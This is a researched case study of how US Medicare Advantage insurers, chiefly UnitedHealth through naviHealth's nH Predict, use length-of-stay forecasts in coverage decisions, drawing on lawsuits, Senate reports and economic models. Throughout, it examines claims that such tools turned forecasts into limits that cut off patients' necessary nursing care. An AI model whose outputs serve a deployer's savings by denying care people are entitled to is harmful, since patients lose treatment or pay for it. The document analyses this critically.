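# Algorithms and coverage denials in US health insurance: a case study in deployer-misaligned AI

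## How Medicare Advantage plans decide what care to pay for

Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme for people aged 65 and older and for some younger people with disabilities. Members can get their benefits from the government through traditional Medicare or from a private insurer through a Medicare Advantage plan. More than half now have a private plan. The largest Medicare Advantage insurers have used algorithms to predict how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, or to sort requests for that care. Patients, journalists and Senate investigators have accused these insurers of using the tools to withhold care that the law requires them to cover.

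Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fell at home in May 2022 and fractured a leg and an ankle. His estate describes the case in its *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth Group, the largest US health insurer. Lokken entered a nursing home as a hospice patient, lay inactive for a month while the bones healed, and then began to improve. He started physical therapy after a doctor removed the splint in late June. UnitedHealth paid for his stay from July 1 to July 20 and then stopped, saying more days were "not medically necessary", although the therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced mobility. The family appealed without success and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month for the nursing home until Lokken died there in July 2023.

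That is a coverage cut-off. Lokken could stay in the nursing home and continue treatment as long as someone other than his plan paid.

The account comes from one side of a lawsuit. The estate blames nH Predict, a program that forecasts how long a patient will stay, but the estate does not give the forecast for Lokken. UnitedHealth told Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions and that it bases them on Medicare's criteria and the member's plan terms. The case was still open in August 2026, when the plaintiffs filed *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026) to stop UnitedHealth from adding a late defence.

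If the plaintiffs are right, nH Predict was deployer-misaligned AI, meaning a system that serves the aims of the organisation using it (its deployer) where those aims conflict with the interests of the people it affects. Such a system can harm patients even when its forecasts are accurate, if the insurer treats them as a reason to stop paying.

### A fixed payment for each member

In traditional Medicare, the government pays hospitals, doctors and nursing homes for the services they provide, so a longer stay costs the government more. In Medicare Advantage, the government pays each plan a set amount per member and the plan takes on the cost of the member's covered care, according to *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The government does not pay more when a member breaks a hip, so the less the plan spends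 on care, the more money it has left.

Federal law limits plans' profits by requiring them to spend at least 85 percent of their revenue on care and quality improvement, and to refund the shortfall if they spend less. Within that limit, a plan can keep what it saves on nursing care or spend it on extras, such as dental coverage, that attract new members.

Plans can save a lot on care after a hospital stay. Senate staff calculated from 2022 data that traditional Medicare spent about $14,650 on an average stay in a skilled nursing facility and about $1,907 on 30 days of nursing and therapy visits at home. A plan paying similar prices would save more than $12,000 for each patient it sent home with visits instead. Plans negotiate their own prices, and little is known about them, so the real saving may differ. Some of those patients will do well at home, but the plan keeps the saving whether or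 not the patient needed the stay.

### What a plan must cover

By law, a Medicare Advantage plan must cover everything that traditional Medicare covers under its hospital and medical benefits, except hospice care, which traditional Medicare continues to pay for. The plan may also offer additional benefits. In both programmes, care must generally be "reasonable and necessary" for diagnosing or treating an illness or injury. The plan judges whether a particular patient meets this standard, and most disputes are about that judgement.

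Post-acute care is care after a hospital stay, provided at home or in one of three kinds of facility. Skilled nursing facilities offer short-term nursing along with physical, occupational and speech therapy. Inpatient rehabilitation facilities give more intensive therapy, such as after a stroke or brain injury. Long-term care hospitals treat people with several serious conditions at once, often with breathing support, for more than 25 days on average. In 2023, traditional Medicare paid an average of $16,000 per stay in a skilled nursing facility, $24,000 in a rehabilitation facility and $43,000 in a long-term care hospital, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) by KFF, a US health policy research organisation.

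Lokken's case turned on the test for a skilled nursing facility. Acentra Health's *Webinar Questions and Answers*, by a company that reviews Medicare appeals, sets the test out from the government's benefit manual:

- The patient needs skilled nursing or therapy every day, of a kind that only licensed professionals can safely give or supervise.
- The care is medically necessary, either to improve the patient's condition or to prevent or slow a decline.
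- The patient needs to receive it as an inpatient, because a lower level of care, such as home visits, would not be safe or effective.

A patient who meets all of these conditions qualifies even with no prospect of full recovery. Help with washing or dressing does not count as skilled care just because a nurse gives it or because the patient has no capable relative at home, whatever hardship that causes.

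Under this test, UnitedHealth's reply to Lokken's appeal looks weak. According to the estate, the company wrote that it had found no acute medical issues and that he could feed himself and needed little help with hygiene and grooming. These facts about personal care are some evidence of how far he had recovered, but they do not settle whether he still needed daily professional therapy in a facility, which was the point in dispute.

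Traditional Medicare also limits coverage to 100 days in a skilled nursing facility for each spell of illness, normally after at least three days in hospital. The patient pays nothing for the first 20 days and a daily co-payment from day 21. Medicare Advantage plans can waive the three-day rule and set their own co-payments within federal limits. Coverage ends before day 100 if the patient stops meeting the test, so whether UnitedHealth broke the rules by paying for only 20 days depends on Lokken's condition on July 20.

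### Prior authorization: whether the patient gets in

Medicare Advantage plans make two separate decisions about a nursing stay, with different paperwork and different routes of appeal, though public debate often treats "denial" as a single event.

The first step is prior authorization, usually while the patient is still in hospital. The hospital sends the doctor's recommendation to the insurer through an online portal or by fax, and the insurer or its contractor compares it with the coverage criteria. A care coordinator, typically a nurse or therapist, may approve the request but may not deny it. Only a medical director, a physician who works for the insurer or contractor, may deny it on medical grounds. UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS all told the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that their automated tools can only approve care and that physicians make every final denial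 on medical grounds.

In traditional Medicare, the patient usually gets the care first, the facility then sends the bill, and any check comes afterwards. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports 52.8 million decisions that year, or 1.7 per member, compared with about 628,000 in traditional Medicare. About 99 percent of Medicare Advantage members need prior authorization for at least some services, and 95 percent are in plans that require it for a skilled nursing stay. The total includes services ranging from chemotherapy to hospital admissions. The government has not collected the figures by type of service, so the total does not show how often plans refused post-acute care or cut a stay short.

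When a plan refuses a request it must send a written denial notice, and the patient can then appeal through five levels:

1. The plan reconsiders its own decision. The patient has 65 days from the date of the notice to ask for this, a period that the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency in charge of Medicare, gives in CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances*.
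2. If the plan upholds the denial or misses its deadline, the case goes automatically to an outside reviewer, the Independent Review Entity, which CMS hires and which has its own doctors.
3. The patient can next take the case to the Office of Medicare Hearings and Appeals, where an administrative law judge can hear it.
4. The Medicare Appeals Council can review the result.
5. The last step is a federal court.

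Early appeals can be decided quickly and still be too late to help. Lokken's estate and seven other plaintiffs describe an example in the *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024). Darlene Buckner had triple bypass surgery in November 2023, and her doctor referred her to inpatient rehabilitation or, failing that, a skilled nursing facility. UnitedHealth refused both, so she went home. A hospital case worker appealed on or around November 16, and UnitedHealth approved the nursing stay the next day, which would count as a successful appeal. By then Buckner had left the hospital and needed a new referral, which delayed her admission until about November 21. Eight days later she was back in hospital with complications. The plaintiffs blame the delay, but that is a medical claim, and the dates alone cannot prove it.

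### Continued-stay review: when the payments stop

Lokken's dispute was over whether UnitedHealth would keep paying for a nursing home stay it was already covering. During a stay, the plan periodically checks whether the patient still meets the coverage test. If it decides that the patient does not, it sets a date for payment to end.

The patient learns that coverage is ending from a Notice of Medicare Non-Coverage. The plan makes the decision, but the nursing home delivers the notice, and its staff may well disagree with the decision. The notice gives the end date and explains how to appeal. The patient receives the detailed reasons only after appealing, according to CMS's *Notices and Forms*.

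Patients can challenge the notice through a "fast appeal", which goes directly to an independent reviewer instead of the plan. The reviewer is a Quality Improvement Organization, a contractor such as Acentra Health that Medicare pays to examine these cases. According to Medicare's web page *Fast appeals*, the nursing home must deliver the notice at least two days before coverage ends, and the patient must appeal by noon on the day before the end date. A patient who gets the notice on Monday for coverage ending on Wednesday therefore has until noon on Tuesday. The patient then receives the detailed explanation, and the reviewer reads the medical records, asks why the patient thinks coverage should continue, and decides by the end of the day after it receives the necessary information.

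A patient who stays in care while waiting for the decision keeps the coverage if the appeal succeeds. If it fails, the patient owes nothing for care before the coverage end date but may have to pay for every day after it, or roughly $400 to $470 a day at the prices Lokken's family paid. The patient can then ask the same organisation for a second review, and after that can appeal to an administrative law judge and then to the Medicare Appeals Council.

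Winning an appeal may not end the dispute either. Glennette Kell, another plaintiff, entered a nursing facility on August 30, 2023 after emergency surgery, with pins and a metal frame holding her leg still. Her doctor expected her to need about three months of care. Two weeks later, UnitedHealth gave notice that it would stop paying on September 16. Kell appealed, and the independent reviewer restored her coverage on September 27. UnitedHealth had sent a second denial the day before, and another notice followed on October 5. The reviewer then sided with UnitedHealth on October 10 and again on October 24. Kell paid about $10,000 to stay. After another operation in November, her doctor again referred her to a skilled nursing facility, but she went home because she expected UnitedHealth to refuse coverage. Counts of denials don't include patients who give up before coverage is refused.

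The plaintiffs say that UnitedHealth tells staff to issue a new denial immediately after every successful appeal, to wear patients down. The dates in Kell's case fit that claim, but an independent reviewer also ruled for UnitedHealth twice in that case. Independent reviewers rejected fast appeals from at least two other plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry. Either the reviewers missed something, or some of these decisions were defensible under Medicare's test. The complaint does not contain the medical records needed to determine which.

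CMS has since changed parts of this process. From January 2025, a plan that sends a repeat notice after losing an appeal must state what has changed in the patient's condition. Fast appeals filed late now go to the independent reviewer instead of the plan, and patients who leave the facility keep their right to appeal, according to *CMS Finalizes Policy Updates for Medicare Advantage Plans for Contract Year 2025*, from ASHA, the professional association for speech and hearing specialists. (Medicare's page on fast appeals still directs patients who miss the deadline to their plan.) Another rule, which CMS (2025) described as closing a loophole, confirms that decisions made while a patient is receiving care can be appealed, as decisions made beforehand can.

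### The companies

Three insurers, UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS Health, had 58 percent of all Medicare Advantage members in 2023. UnitedHealthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, paid $2.5 billion in 2020 for naviHealth, which manages post-acute care for insurers and makes nH Predict. Humana has had a contract with naviHealth since 2017, three years before its largest rival bought the company. CVS Health sells its Medicare Advantage plans under the name of Aetna, an insurer it owns.

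Cigna, another large insurer, owns EviCore, which handles prior authorization for Cigna and other insurers. Cigna faces lawsuits over a different tool, PxDx, which plaintiffs say it used to reject claims in bulk. Cigna denies wrongdoing.

These ties affect who gains from a shorter stay. After 2020, UnitedHealth Group owned both naviHealth, which forecast how long patients would need care, and the insurer that paid for each extra day. Humana paid for its own members' care but bought naviHealth's services, so naviHealth's gain from a shorter stay depended on its contract with Humana.

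## Theory: how an insurer's incentives can turn a prediction into a limit

The insurer or its contractor picks the prediction tool, decides which predictions should prompt a review or a denial, and sets targets for its staff. Patients have no say in which tool is used. If the tool underestimates how long a patient needs care and the plan acts on that prediction, the plan saves money, while the patient goes without care or pays for it.

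Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one party, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent, whose interests differ and whose work the principal cannot fully check. Medicare Advantage involves several such delegations in sequence. The government and the member rely on the plan to judge what care is necessary. The plan may rely on a contractor such as naviHealth, and the contractor relies on its staff, who rely in part on software.

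*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) applies this theory to AI. It starts from the fact that no contract can list every situation in advance. Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase turns up in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it because law and custom fill the gap. A robot that earns rewards only for moving boxes will knock the vase over. Medicare's "reasonable and necessary" standard leaves similar gaps that clinicians are supposed to fill with judgement. A forecast gives only a number of days, so someone still has to check whether the patient meets the coverage test when those days run out.

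Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom: when only part of a job is easy to measure, strong rewards for that part draw effort away from the rest. A school that pays teachers by test scores gets more test practice and less creative problem-solving. A care coordinator's employer can easily measure how long a patient stayed, but not whether the patient was ready to leave. A strict target for length of stay is therefore likely to shorten some stays that should have continued, even if nobody at the insurer wants that. A contract with a weaker target, or no target, is sometimes better.

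Requiring a physician to sign every denial may not solve this. Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to put one's own choice into effect. A medical director has formal authority over denials but may know the patient only through a file that software has assembled. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, warn that such summaries can give reviewers a preconceived idea of the right answer. They also report concern that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely. *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* points out that software can also influence a clinician's decision earlier, by selecting requests for extra scrutiny or flagging documents as missing.

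### Inaccurate, misapplied or tuned to save money

A prediction can be wrong because the tool lacks relevant data. Tools that assess when a patient can safely leave a rehabilitation hospital rarely have data on the support available at home, according to Stanford Health Policy's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care* (2026). Without that data, a tool cannot distinguish a patient whose spouse can help at night from one who lives alone. Better data can reduce such errors, but the insurer has more reason to look for forecasts that are too long, which may cost it money, than for those that are too short, which may save it money.

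An accurate prediction can also be the wrong basis for a decision. For example, five patients with the same diagnosis and similar records might need 8, 10, 14, 20 and 33 days in a nursing facility. Their average is 17 days, so a model that predicts 17 for each of them is right on average. If the plan stops paying after day 17, three of the patients have already gone home, but the one who needs 20 days loses 3 days of necessary care and the one who needs 33 loses 16.

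The plan could avoid this without changing the model by using day 17 only as a prompt for a nurse to examine the two remaining patients. The nurse would find that both still need care, and the plan could keep paying. Choosing a different limit would not help much. A limit at the median, 14 days, would remove 25 needed days, and only a limit of 33 days or more would remove none. Medicare's own test is based on the patient's condition and sets no standard number of days within the 100-day maximum.

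The limit also distorts the data for the next model. If nobody pays privately to stay longer, the five stays last 8, 10, 14, 17 and 17 days, an average of 13.2. A model trained on these records would predict about 13 days, and a new limit of 13 would lower the next average to 11.4. The predictions would fall further below the time patients need, even though each model would accurately predict how long they stay.

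Mello and colleagues warn that a model trained on an insurer's past decisions learns from past denials as if they were correct, and so repeats the mistakes among them. In KFF Health News' *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow*, Mello says AI could "replicate a bad human system". An insurer can also deliberately build its interests into a tool through the goal it gives the model or the threshold it sets. For example, CVS tested an approval model at a setting called "Maximize savings", according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations.

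More data helps make predictions more accurate, but it doesn't fix the problem of a coverage limit set at the average. It can also make a model trained on wrongful denials better at reproducing them.

### What a denial is worth to the plan

A simple calculation shows roughly how strong the incentive to deny is. Let C be the cost of the nursing stay the doctor requested, and h the cost of the substitute, such as home visits. Let a be the share of denials that patients appeal, and r the share of those appeals that succeed.

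If the plan approves the stay, it pays C. If it denies the stay, the patient appeals and wins in a share a × r of cases, and the plan pays C after all. In the remaining cases it pays h. The average cost after a denial is therefore (a × r × C) + (1 − a × r) × h. Subtracting this from C gives the plan's average gain:

gain per denial = (1 − a × r) × (C − h)

The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) reports in *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) that patients and providers appealed 18 percent of refusals of nursing facility admission in June 2024 (a), and that insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed refusals (r). C and h are the traditional Medicare averages given earlier, $14,650 and $1,907.

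(1 − 0.18 × 0.95) × ($14,650 − $1,907) = 0.829 × $12,743 ≈ $10,560

On these figures the plan saves about $10,560 per denial, although it loses nearly every appeal. A denial certain to survive any appeal would save $12,743. The prospect of losing 95 percent of appeals takes only about $2,180 off that, because so few patients appeal. If everyone appealed and still won 95 percent of the time, the gain would fall to about $640. (The success rate would probably drop, since people with weaker cases would appeal too.)

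The calculation assumes that the plan pays traditional Medicare's prices, that every patient whose denial stands gets home visits, and that a successful appeal costs the plan the full price of the stay. Delay can lower the real cost. Jennifer Oliva, a law professor at Indiana University, notes that an insurer might save money if a seriously ill patient dies before the appeal ends.

The formula also leaves out the cost of handling requests and appeals, which is probably small by comparison. In an October 2022 presentation, CVS estimated that automating up to 174,000 reviews of inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs, or about $76 per review. It estimated the savings from 225,000 denials at $2.5 billion, or about $11,100 per denial. That is close to the formula's result, but the match is partly luck, because CVS's figure covers all its lines of business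 and other kinds of inpatient stay.

Denials would stop saving the plan money if they led to large enough costs later. Suppose a return to hospital costs the plan $20,000. Sending patients home would have to raise the chance of a return by about 64 percentage points to cancel the saving. Regulators could also cancel it by fining the plan for each reversed denial, but at the 2024 appeal rate the fine would have to be about $61,800. If every patient appealed and the same share of appeals succeeded, about $670 would be enough. Fines for reversed denials are therefore a weak deterrent unless many more patients appeal.

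A plan already at the 85 percent spending minimum could not keep the saving as profit.

### Why a plan might still approve care, and why review can help

Insurers gain from denials, but other incentives also affect their decisions. Plans approved over 93 percent of requests between 2019 and 2023, according to Stanford Health Policy. Mello and colleagues write that insurers' incentives "pull in both directions". Automatic approvals, for example, save staff time and spare patients a delay.

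The insurers' defenders can also apply the principal-agent argument to nursing homes. A nursing home that is paid by the day has a reason to keep patients longer than they need. *Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for Value-Based Health Insurance* criticizes fee-for-service payment in general for rewarding volume over value. Unnecessary days keep patients away from home and can cost them co-payments. On this view, a forecast based on similar patients is useful because it gives the reviewer a benchmark that does not come from the nursing home.

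Members may share in the savings. Kyle and Keating (2024) explain in *The Promise and Perils of Oncology Care in Medicare Advantage* that plans can offer lower co-payments, a cap on out-of-pocket costs, and dental and vision benefits because they restrict networks and coverage. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and colleagues (2026) accept that some denials may be justified to curb low-value care, though they consider others wrongful and harmful. Some studies find that Medicare Advantage members use less post-acute care and do as well or better.

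This is a good argument for checking whether patients still need care, but not for giving them all the same limit. Suppose the nursing home in the earlier example keeps all five patients for 33 days each, a total of 165 days, of which 80 are unnecessary. A limit of 17 days each cuts the total to 85, exactly what the group needs. But three patients still get a total of 19 days they do not need, and the other two lose a total of 19 days they do need.

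Competition might restrain a plan that refuses too much, since members can leave and Medicare publishes a star rating of each plan. Humana told staff in a training presentation that reversals by Maximus, the independent reviewer, affect the company's rating. A plan can avoid such reversals by approving coverage when the patient first appeals, before the case reaches Maximus. Senate staff suggest this may be one reason plans reverse so many of their own denials. The rating gives a plan much less reason to avoid the original denial, which most patients never appeal.

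Most people also choose a plan before the fall or stroke that puts them in a nursing home. They can leave afterwards. Members who develop a complex condition are more likely than others to switch to traditional Medicare the next year, according to a study covered by Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). But a plan may have little reason to keep these members if their care costs more than Medicare pays the plan for them.

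Plans respond to these pressures in different ways. *Prior authorization and utilization management for post-acute home health in Medicare Advantage* draws on interviews with 44 leaders of plans, post-acute management companies and home health agencies. The plans and management companies gave varying motives for requiring approval, and both plans and agencies found the process burdensome.

The government can also change what it rewards. It is testing AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare through a programme called WISeR, and plans to adjust payments based on measures that include successful appeals, clear explanations and patients' clinical outcomes. These adjustments would reward parts of the job that a simple savings target leaves out.

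### Is "misaligned" the right word?

AI researchers often call a system "misaligned" when it does something its designers did not want, but a prediction tool that helps an insurer cut spending may be doing just what the insurer wanted. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment, which is alignment with the operator's goals, from social alignment, which takes account of everyone the system affects. They give the example of an algorithm that keeps people engaged on a social network but increases political polarization, and that the operator leaves unchanged after finding this out. A tool that saves an insurer money by cutting off necessary care would likewise be directly aligned but socially misaligned.

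Other definitions fit this case less well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI misaligned when it acts on a goal that differs from the true welfare of the relevant people, including others it affects. But they are mainly concerned with designers who fail to specify what they want, and an insurer may have specified exactly what it wants. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) also counts systems as misaligned when they favour the developer at the user's expense, but in a coverage decision the users are the insurer's staff, and the patient may never see the tool.

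Another approach, from legal scholarship, is based on loyalty. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that a platform has secretly instructed to favour certain sellers, even when they charge more. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that a company can breach its duties to users even when nobody suffers harm, and that the duties fall on whoever controls the system. By that standard, an insurer's conflict of interest could be wrong even when the patient was ready to go home. But Lange's argument concerns assistants that people use and come to rely on over time, from companies that have expressly or implicitly undertaken to act in their users' interest. It is debatable whether a Medicare Advantage plan has undertaken to do that for its members.

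The problem could also reasonably be called ordinary misuse, the word Mello and colleagues use for what regulation should prevent. A length-of-stay forecast has no aims of its own, and a hospital could use the same forecast to find a bed, or a family could use it to prepare for a patient's return. Calling the tool misaligned could draw attention away from the people who decided how to use it.

One way to test whether the fault lies in the tool or its use is to imagine giving the tool to an organisation that gains nothing from shorter stays. An accurate average would probably do no harm there, because nobody would have a financial reason to treat it as a limit. The fault would then lie in how the insurer uses it. A model trained on years of wrongful denials, or tuned to maximise savings, could still favour refusal there, because the insurer's interests have become part of the model. An inaccurate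 forecast could do harm anywhere, but that is an ordinary defect unless the insurer leaves it uncorrected because it saves money.

"Misuse" is also an imperfect term because it suggests that someone has used a tool against its intended purpose. But if an insurer chooses the threshold and the staff targets to reduce spending, early cut-offs may be the normal result. "Deployer-misaligned" reasonably describes the whole arrangement of software, threshold, targets and staff, as long as the insurer remains responsible for it.

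Korinek and Balwit argue that more robust implementation can address failures of direct alignment, while conflicts between an operator and other people call for governance. A more accurate forecast would not, by itself, change how much a plan saves by refusing to pay for a stay.

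## What nH Predict does, and how UnitedHealth says it is used

nH Predict compares a patient with earlier patients and forecasts, among other things, how many days the patient will spend in a skilled nursing facility. The company SeniorMetrix first developed it, and naviHealth has used it in its work for several insurers besides UnitedHealthcare. Other insurers have similar tools. Elevance, Cigna and CVS Health have all bought this kind of technology, according to Ross and Herman, reporters for the health news site STAT.

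The most detailed public descriptions of nH Predict come from naviHealth's papers and from *Post-Acute Care Management Program for Medicare Advantage Members*, an undated guide that Highmark, an insurer in Pennsylvania and West Virginia, wrote for nursing facilities.

### From an assessment to a number of days

A care coordinator first uses assessments written by therapists and nurses to answer a set of questions about what the patient can do. The answers produce scores for basic mobility (such as climbing stairs), daily activity (such as bathing and dressing) and applied cognition (such as memory and communication).

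The questions come from a measure that Boston University designed for post-acute care. The full bank has 269 questions, but the user needs to answer only 20 to 25, according to *Can Value-Based Rehabilitation in Skilled Nursing be Achieved with PDPM?* (Leibensberger, 2019), a white paper by a naviHealth director. The software chooses questions to suit the patient. If someone can climb stairs, for example, it need not ask whether they can sit up in bed. It then calculates the scores with item response theory, a statistical method that assigns each task a difficulty and finds the level of ability that best fits the answers.

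The tool's printed report lists the patient's gender, date of birth, admission date, main diagnosis group and usual living setting, such as home alone or assisted living, according to MedCity News' *How naviHealth is harnessing data to improve patient outcomes* (2018). naviHealth also ranks the severity of the patient's other illnesses and assigns the main diagnosis to one of 17 groups.

naviHealth then looks for similar patients in its database. It has collected records since the mid-1990s and had about 4 million in 2018. Highmark gives a figure of more than 6 million. These are records, and one person may have several.

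Leibensberger describes matching patients on function at admission, severity of other illnesses and diagnosis group. Age and living situation are not on this list, but Highmark tells facilities that the tool considers a person's normal living situation. It is therefore unclear whether a patient who lives alone gets a different number of days from an otherwise similar patient who lives with a spouse.

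The resulting report, called an Outcome Report, forecasts:

- the length of the nursing facility stay
- the hours of therapy needed each day
- how much function the patient will regain
- the risk of a return to hospital
- the hours of help the patient will need from caregivers after leaving
- where the patient is likely to go next.

Adding the forecast length of stay to the admission date gives an expected discharge date.

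The insurer usually authorizes only three to five days at first, not the whole forecast stay. Care coordinators repeat the function assessment at least every seven days, according to naviHealth's *Partnering for Success in the Patient Driven Payment Model (PDPM)* (2020), a set of slides for nursing facilities. Leibensberger writes that staff adjust the expected length of stay when they find obstacles to discharge. Highmark describes the updates as changes in function scores, so facilities may not receive a new number of days each time.

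### A forecast or a target

According to Leibensberger, the comparison records came from a "Best Practice" dataset of the top-performing nursing facilities, which naviHealth selected for their efficiency and their patients' gains in function. On this account, the tool's figures are more demanding than an ordinary forecast of how long similar patients usually stay. If similar patients stay 14 days in those facilities and 18 days elsewhere, the tool's figure would be close to 14. A patient in an ordinary facility who stayed the usual 18 days would then seem to be overstaying by four days. Leibensberger calls the figures for days and therapy hours "utilization targets".

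The paper includes results for one large health plan in the Northeast from 2014 to 2019. The average stay fell from a high of 18.7 days, 29 percent above target, to a low of 14.1 days, 3 percent below target. Both figures imply a target of about 14.5 days (18.7 ÷ 1.29 and 14.1 ÷ 0.97), so the target barely changed while stays got shorter.

naviHealth presents this as a success. Patients' function at discharge stayed about the same, returns to hospital fell by 3 percent, and the share of patients going back to the community rose by roughly 4 to 6 percent. Patients also received slightly more therapy per week. If these results hold up, many of the lost days were unnecessary. But the paper compares the plan only with its own past, and other changes in care over five years could explain some of the improvement. Leibensberger also warns against concluding that 14.1 days is right for everyone,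 since each group of patients has its own target.

The same results make the tool's accuracy harder to judge, since patients may have left on the predicted day only because staff had planned for them to leave then.

The weight given to the forecast also depends on the insurer. Highmark calls the tool a guideline and a starting point for discussion, but it also tells facilities that the Outcome Report determines how much therapy a patient needs and that they should provide therapy in line with the report. Highmark paid some Pennsylvania facilities according to the level of therapy, which naviHealth set using nH Predict, and could reject a bill for a higher level. A facility that disagreed could send clinical evidence to naviHealth, where a medical director would review any case that did not seem to justify a change. This arrangement affected the daily rate Highmark paid, not the date on which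 coverage ended.

### The forecast of 16.6 days

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained an Outcome Report for a patient who entered a skilled nursing facility on June 3, 2019. The report's forecast, now public, was 16.6 days, based on the experience of "similar patients". The patient's attorney told the subcommittee that naviHealth issued a denial on the patient's 17th day there.

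If June 3 was day 1, day 17 was June 19, and a stay of 16.6 days would end during that day. This close match could mean that naviHealth treated the forecast as a limit, or that the forecast was accurate and the patient recovered on schedule. The patient's medical condition on June 19 would help distinguish these explanations, but the Senate report does not describe it. It is also unclear from the attorney's account whether day 17 was the date of the notice or the last day of coverage. If it was the date of the notice, the required two days' warning would have allowed the patient to stay past the forecast.

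A single case chosen by an attorney cannot show how often this happened. It is also weak evidence about UnitedHealthcare. The patient was admitted four weeks before naviHealth began managing post-acute care for UnitedHealthcare's Medicare Advantage plans, around July 1, 2019, and so was presumably a member of another insurer's plan.

### UnitedHealth's account

UnitedHealth's fullest public explanation of nH Predict is in a February 2026 court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses*. The company's lawyers wrote it to limit the documents that Lokken's estate and the other plaintiffs could demand. Its facts about naviHealth come mainly from written declarations by Allysia Druga and Andrea Vogler.

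naviHealth has about 2,300 clinicians. Roughly 2,000 are care coordinators, of whom 460 work on prior authorization and 1,500 on continued-stay reviews. Since coordinators cannot deny care, they refer any case in which they cannot establish medical necessity to one of about 122 medical directors. These physicians have eight to twelve weeks of training when they join, and UnitedHealth says they judge each case individually against Medicare's criteria.

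The filing describes nH Predict as a planning support tool. If the forecast suggests that a patient will need help at home, the coordinator can arrange home care, order safety equipment or look for another place for the patient to live before discharge. UnitedHealth says that naviHealth does not use the tool to deny care, and that medical directors make their decisions without relying on it.

Coordinators use the forecast to help set the dates of continued-stay reviews. By each date, the coordinator collects records from the facility and either authorizes more days or refers the case to a medical director. UnitedHealth says that coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgement, and that regular reviews are consistent with the assessments Medicare already requires.

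The forecast could therefore influence denials even if every physician ignores it, because a medical director can stop coverage only in a case that a coordinator has referred. An earlier review does no harm if the reviewers judge correctly, but if they sometimes make mistakes, each additional review adds to the risk that a patient wrongly loses coverage. For example, if each review wrongly ended coverage for 5 percent of patients who still qualify, a patient reviewed four times before recovering would face a risk of about 19 percent (1 − 0.95⁴). There is no public information on how much nH Predict changes the number or timing of reviews.

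There are about 16 coordinators for every medical director, so the physicians also depend heavily on the coordinators' work. A coordinator who knows that a patient has passed the forecast date may be quicker to doubt that the stay is still necessary, particularly under pressure to meet a length-of-stay target. UnitedHealth agreed to provide the criteria it uses to evaluate medical directors, and documents showing that their pay does not depend on how many requests they approve or deny. It objected to providing performance measures for coordinators, arguing that coordinators do not make denials. That argument addresses the narrow legal question of who made the final decision, but not how a case reached the physician.

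UnitedHealth's statement that physicians do not *rely* on the forecast is also weaker than a statement that they never see it.

UnitedHealth Group also says in the filing that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation facilities or long-term care hospitals, and that the model draws only on data from skilled nursing facilities. Highmark's guide partly supports this, since it lists different criteria for admission to those other facilities, but it also describes the database as covering the whole range of care. The filing and the guide could both be correct if naviHealth holds more data than the model uses.

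Second, coordinators have not used nH Predict for any part of prior authorization since May 2023. If both statements are correct, the tool played no part in the refusals that Darlene Buckner received in November 2023. Lokken's case, however, concerned continued-stay review, where the company accepts that coordinators use the tool.

### Whether the tool helped decide where patients went

The parties agree that nH Predict estimates lengths of stay and that coordinators use it for patients in nursing facilities. They disagree about whether it replaced physicians' judgement in denials. Senate investigators also raised a question about its use while patients were still in hospital, before admission to a nursing facility.

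A January 2022 UnitedHealthcare presentation about naviHealth shows the "Journey" of a hypothetical patient. According to notes under the graphic, the care coordinator completes nH Predict in the hospital "to determine optimal" placement after discharge, then issues an authorization for health plan patients. In October 2024, UnitedHealthcare told the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that nH Predict did not make prior authorization decisions about admission to nursing facilities, and that the document is wrong if it suggests otherwise.

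The notes are weak evidence of denials, because nobody has established who wrote them or for whom, and they describe a coordinator approving a placement, not a physician refusing one. They are better evidence that naviHealth used the tool to recommend a placement, because Highmark describes the same step. Highmark says in its guide that a naviHealth coordinator completes an nH Predict assessment before the patient leaves hospital, to determine the most appropriate setting. The guide's sample report compares the expected results of going to a skilled nursing facility with those of going home with visits.

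UnitedHealth's later filing also makes it harder to dismiss the slide as a simple mistake. The company says there that coordinators have not used the tool in prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests that they did before then, and that would include January 2022. This does not contradict the company's reply to the Senate, because a coordinator could have used the forecast to suggest home care over a nursing facility while a physician made any formal denial. But a recommendation can affect a patient's care without a denial, for example if it persuades the hospital not to request a nursing facility.

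The filing does not explain why the practice ended in May 2023. The Senate subcommittee opened its inquiry on May 17 of that year, two months after STAT published its first investigation of naviHealth. The timing suggests that this scrutiny may have prompted the change, but the company may also have had ordinary business reasons.

### What outsiders have not been able to test

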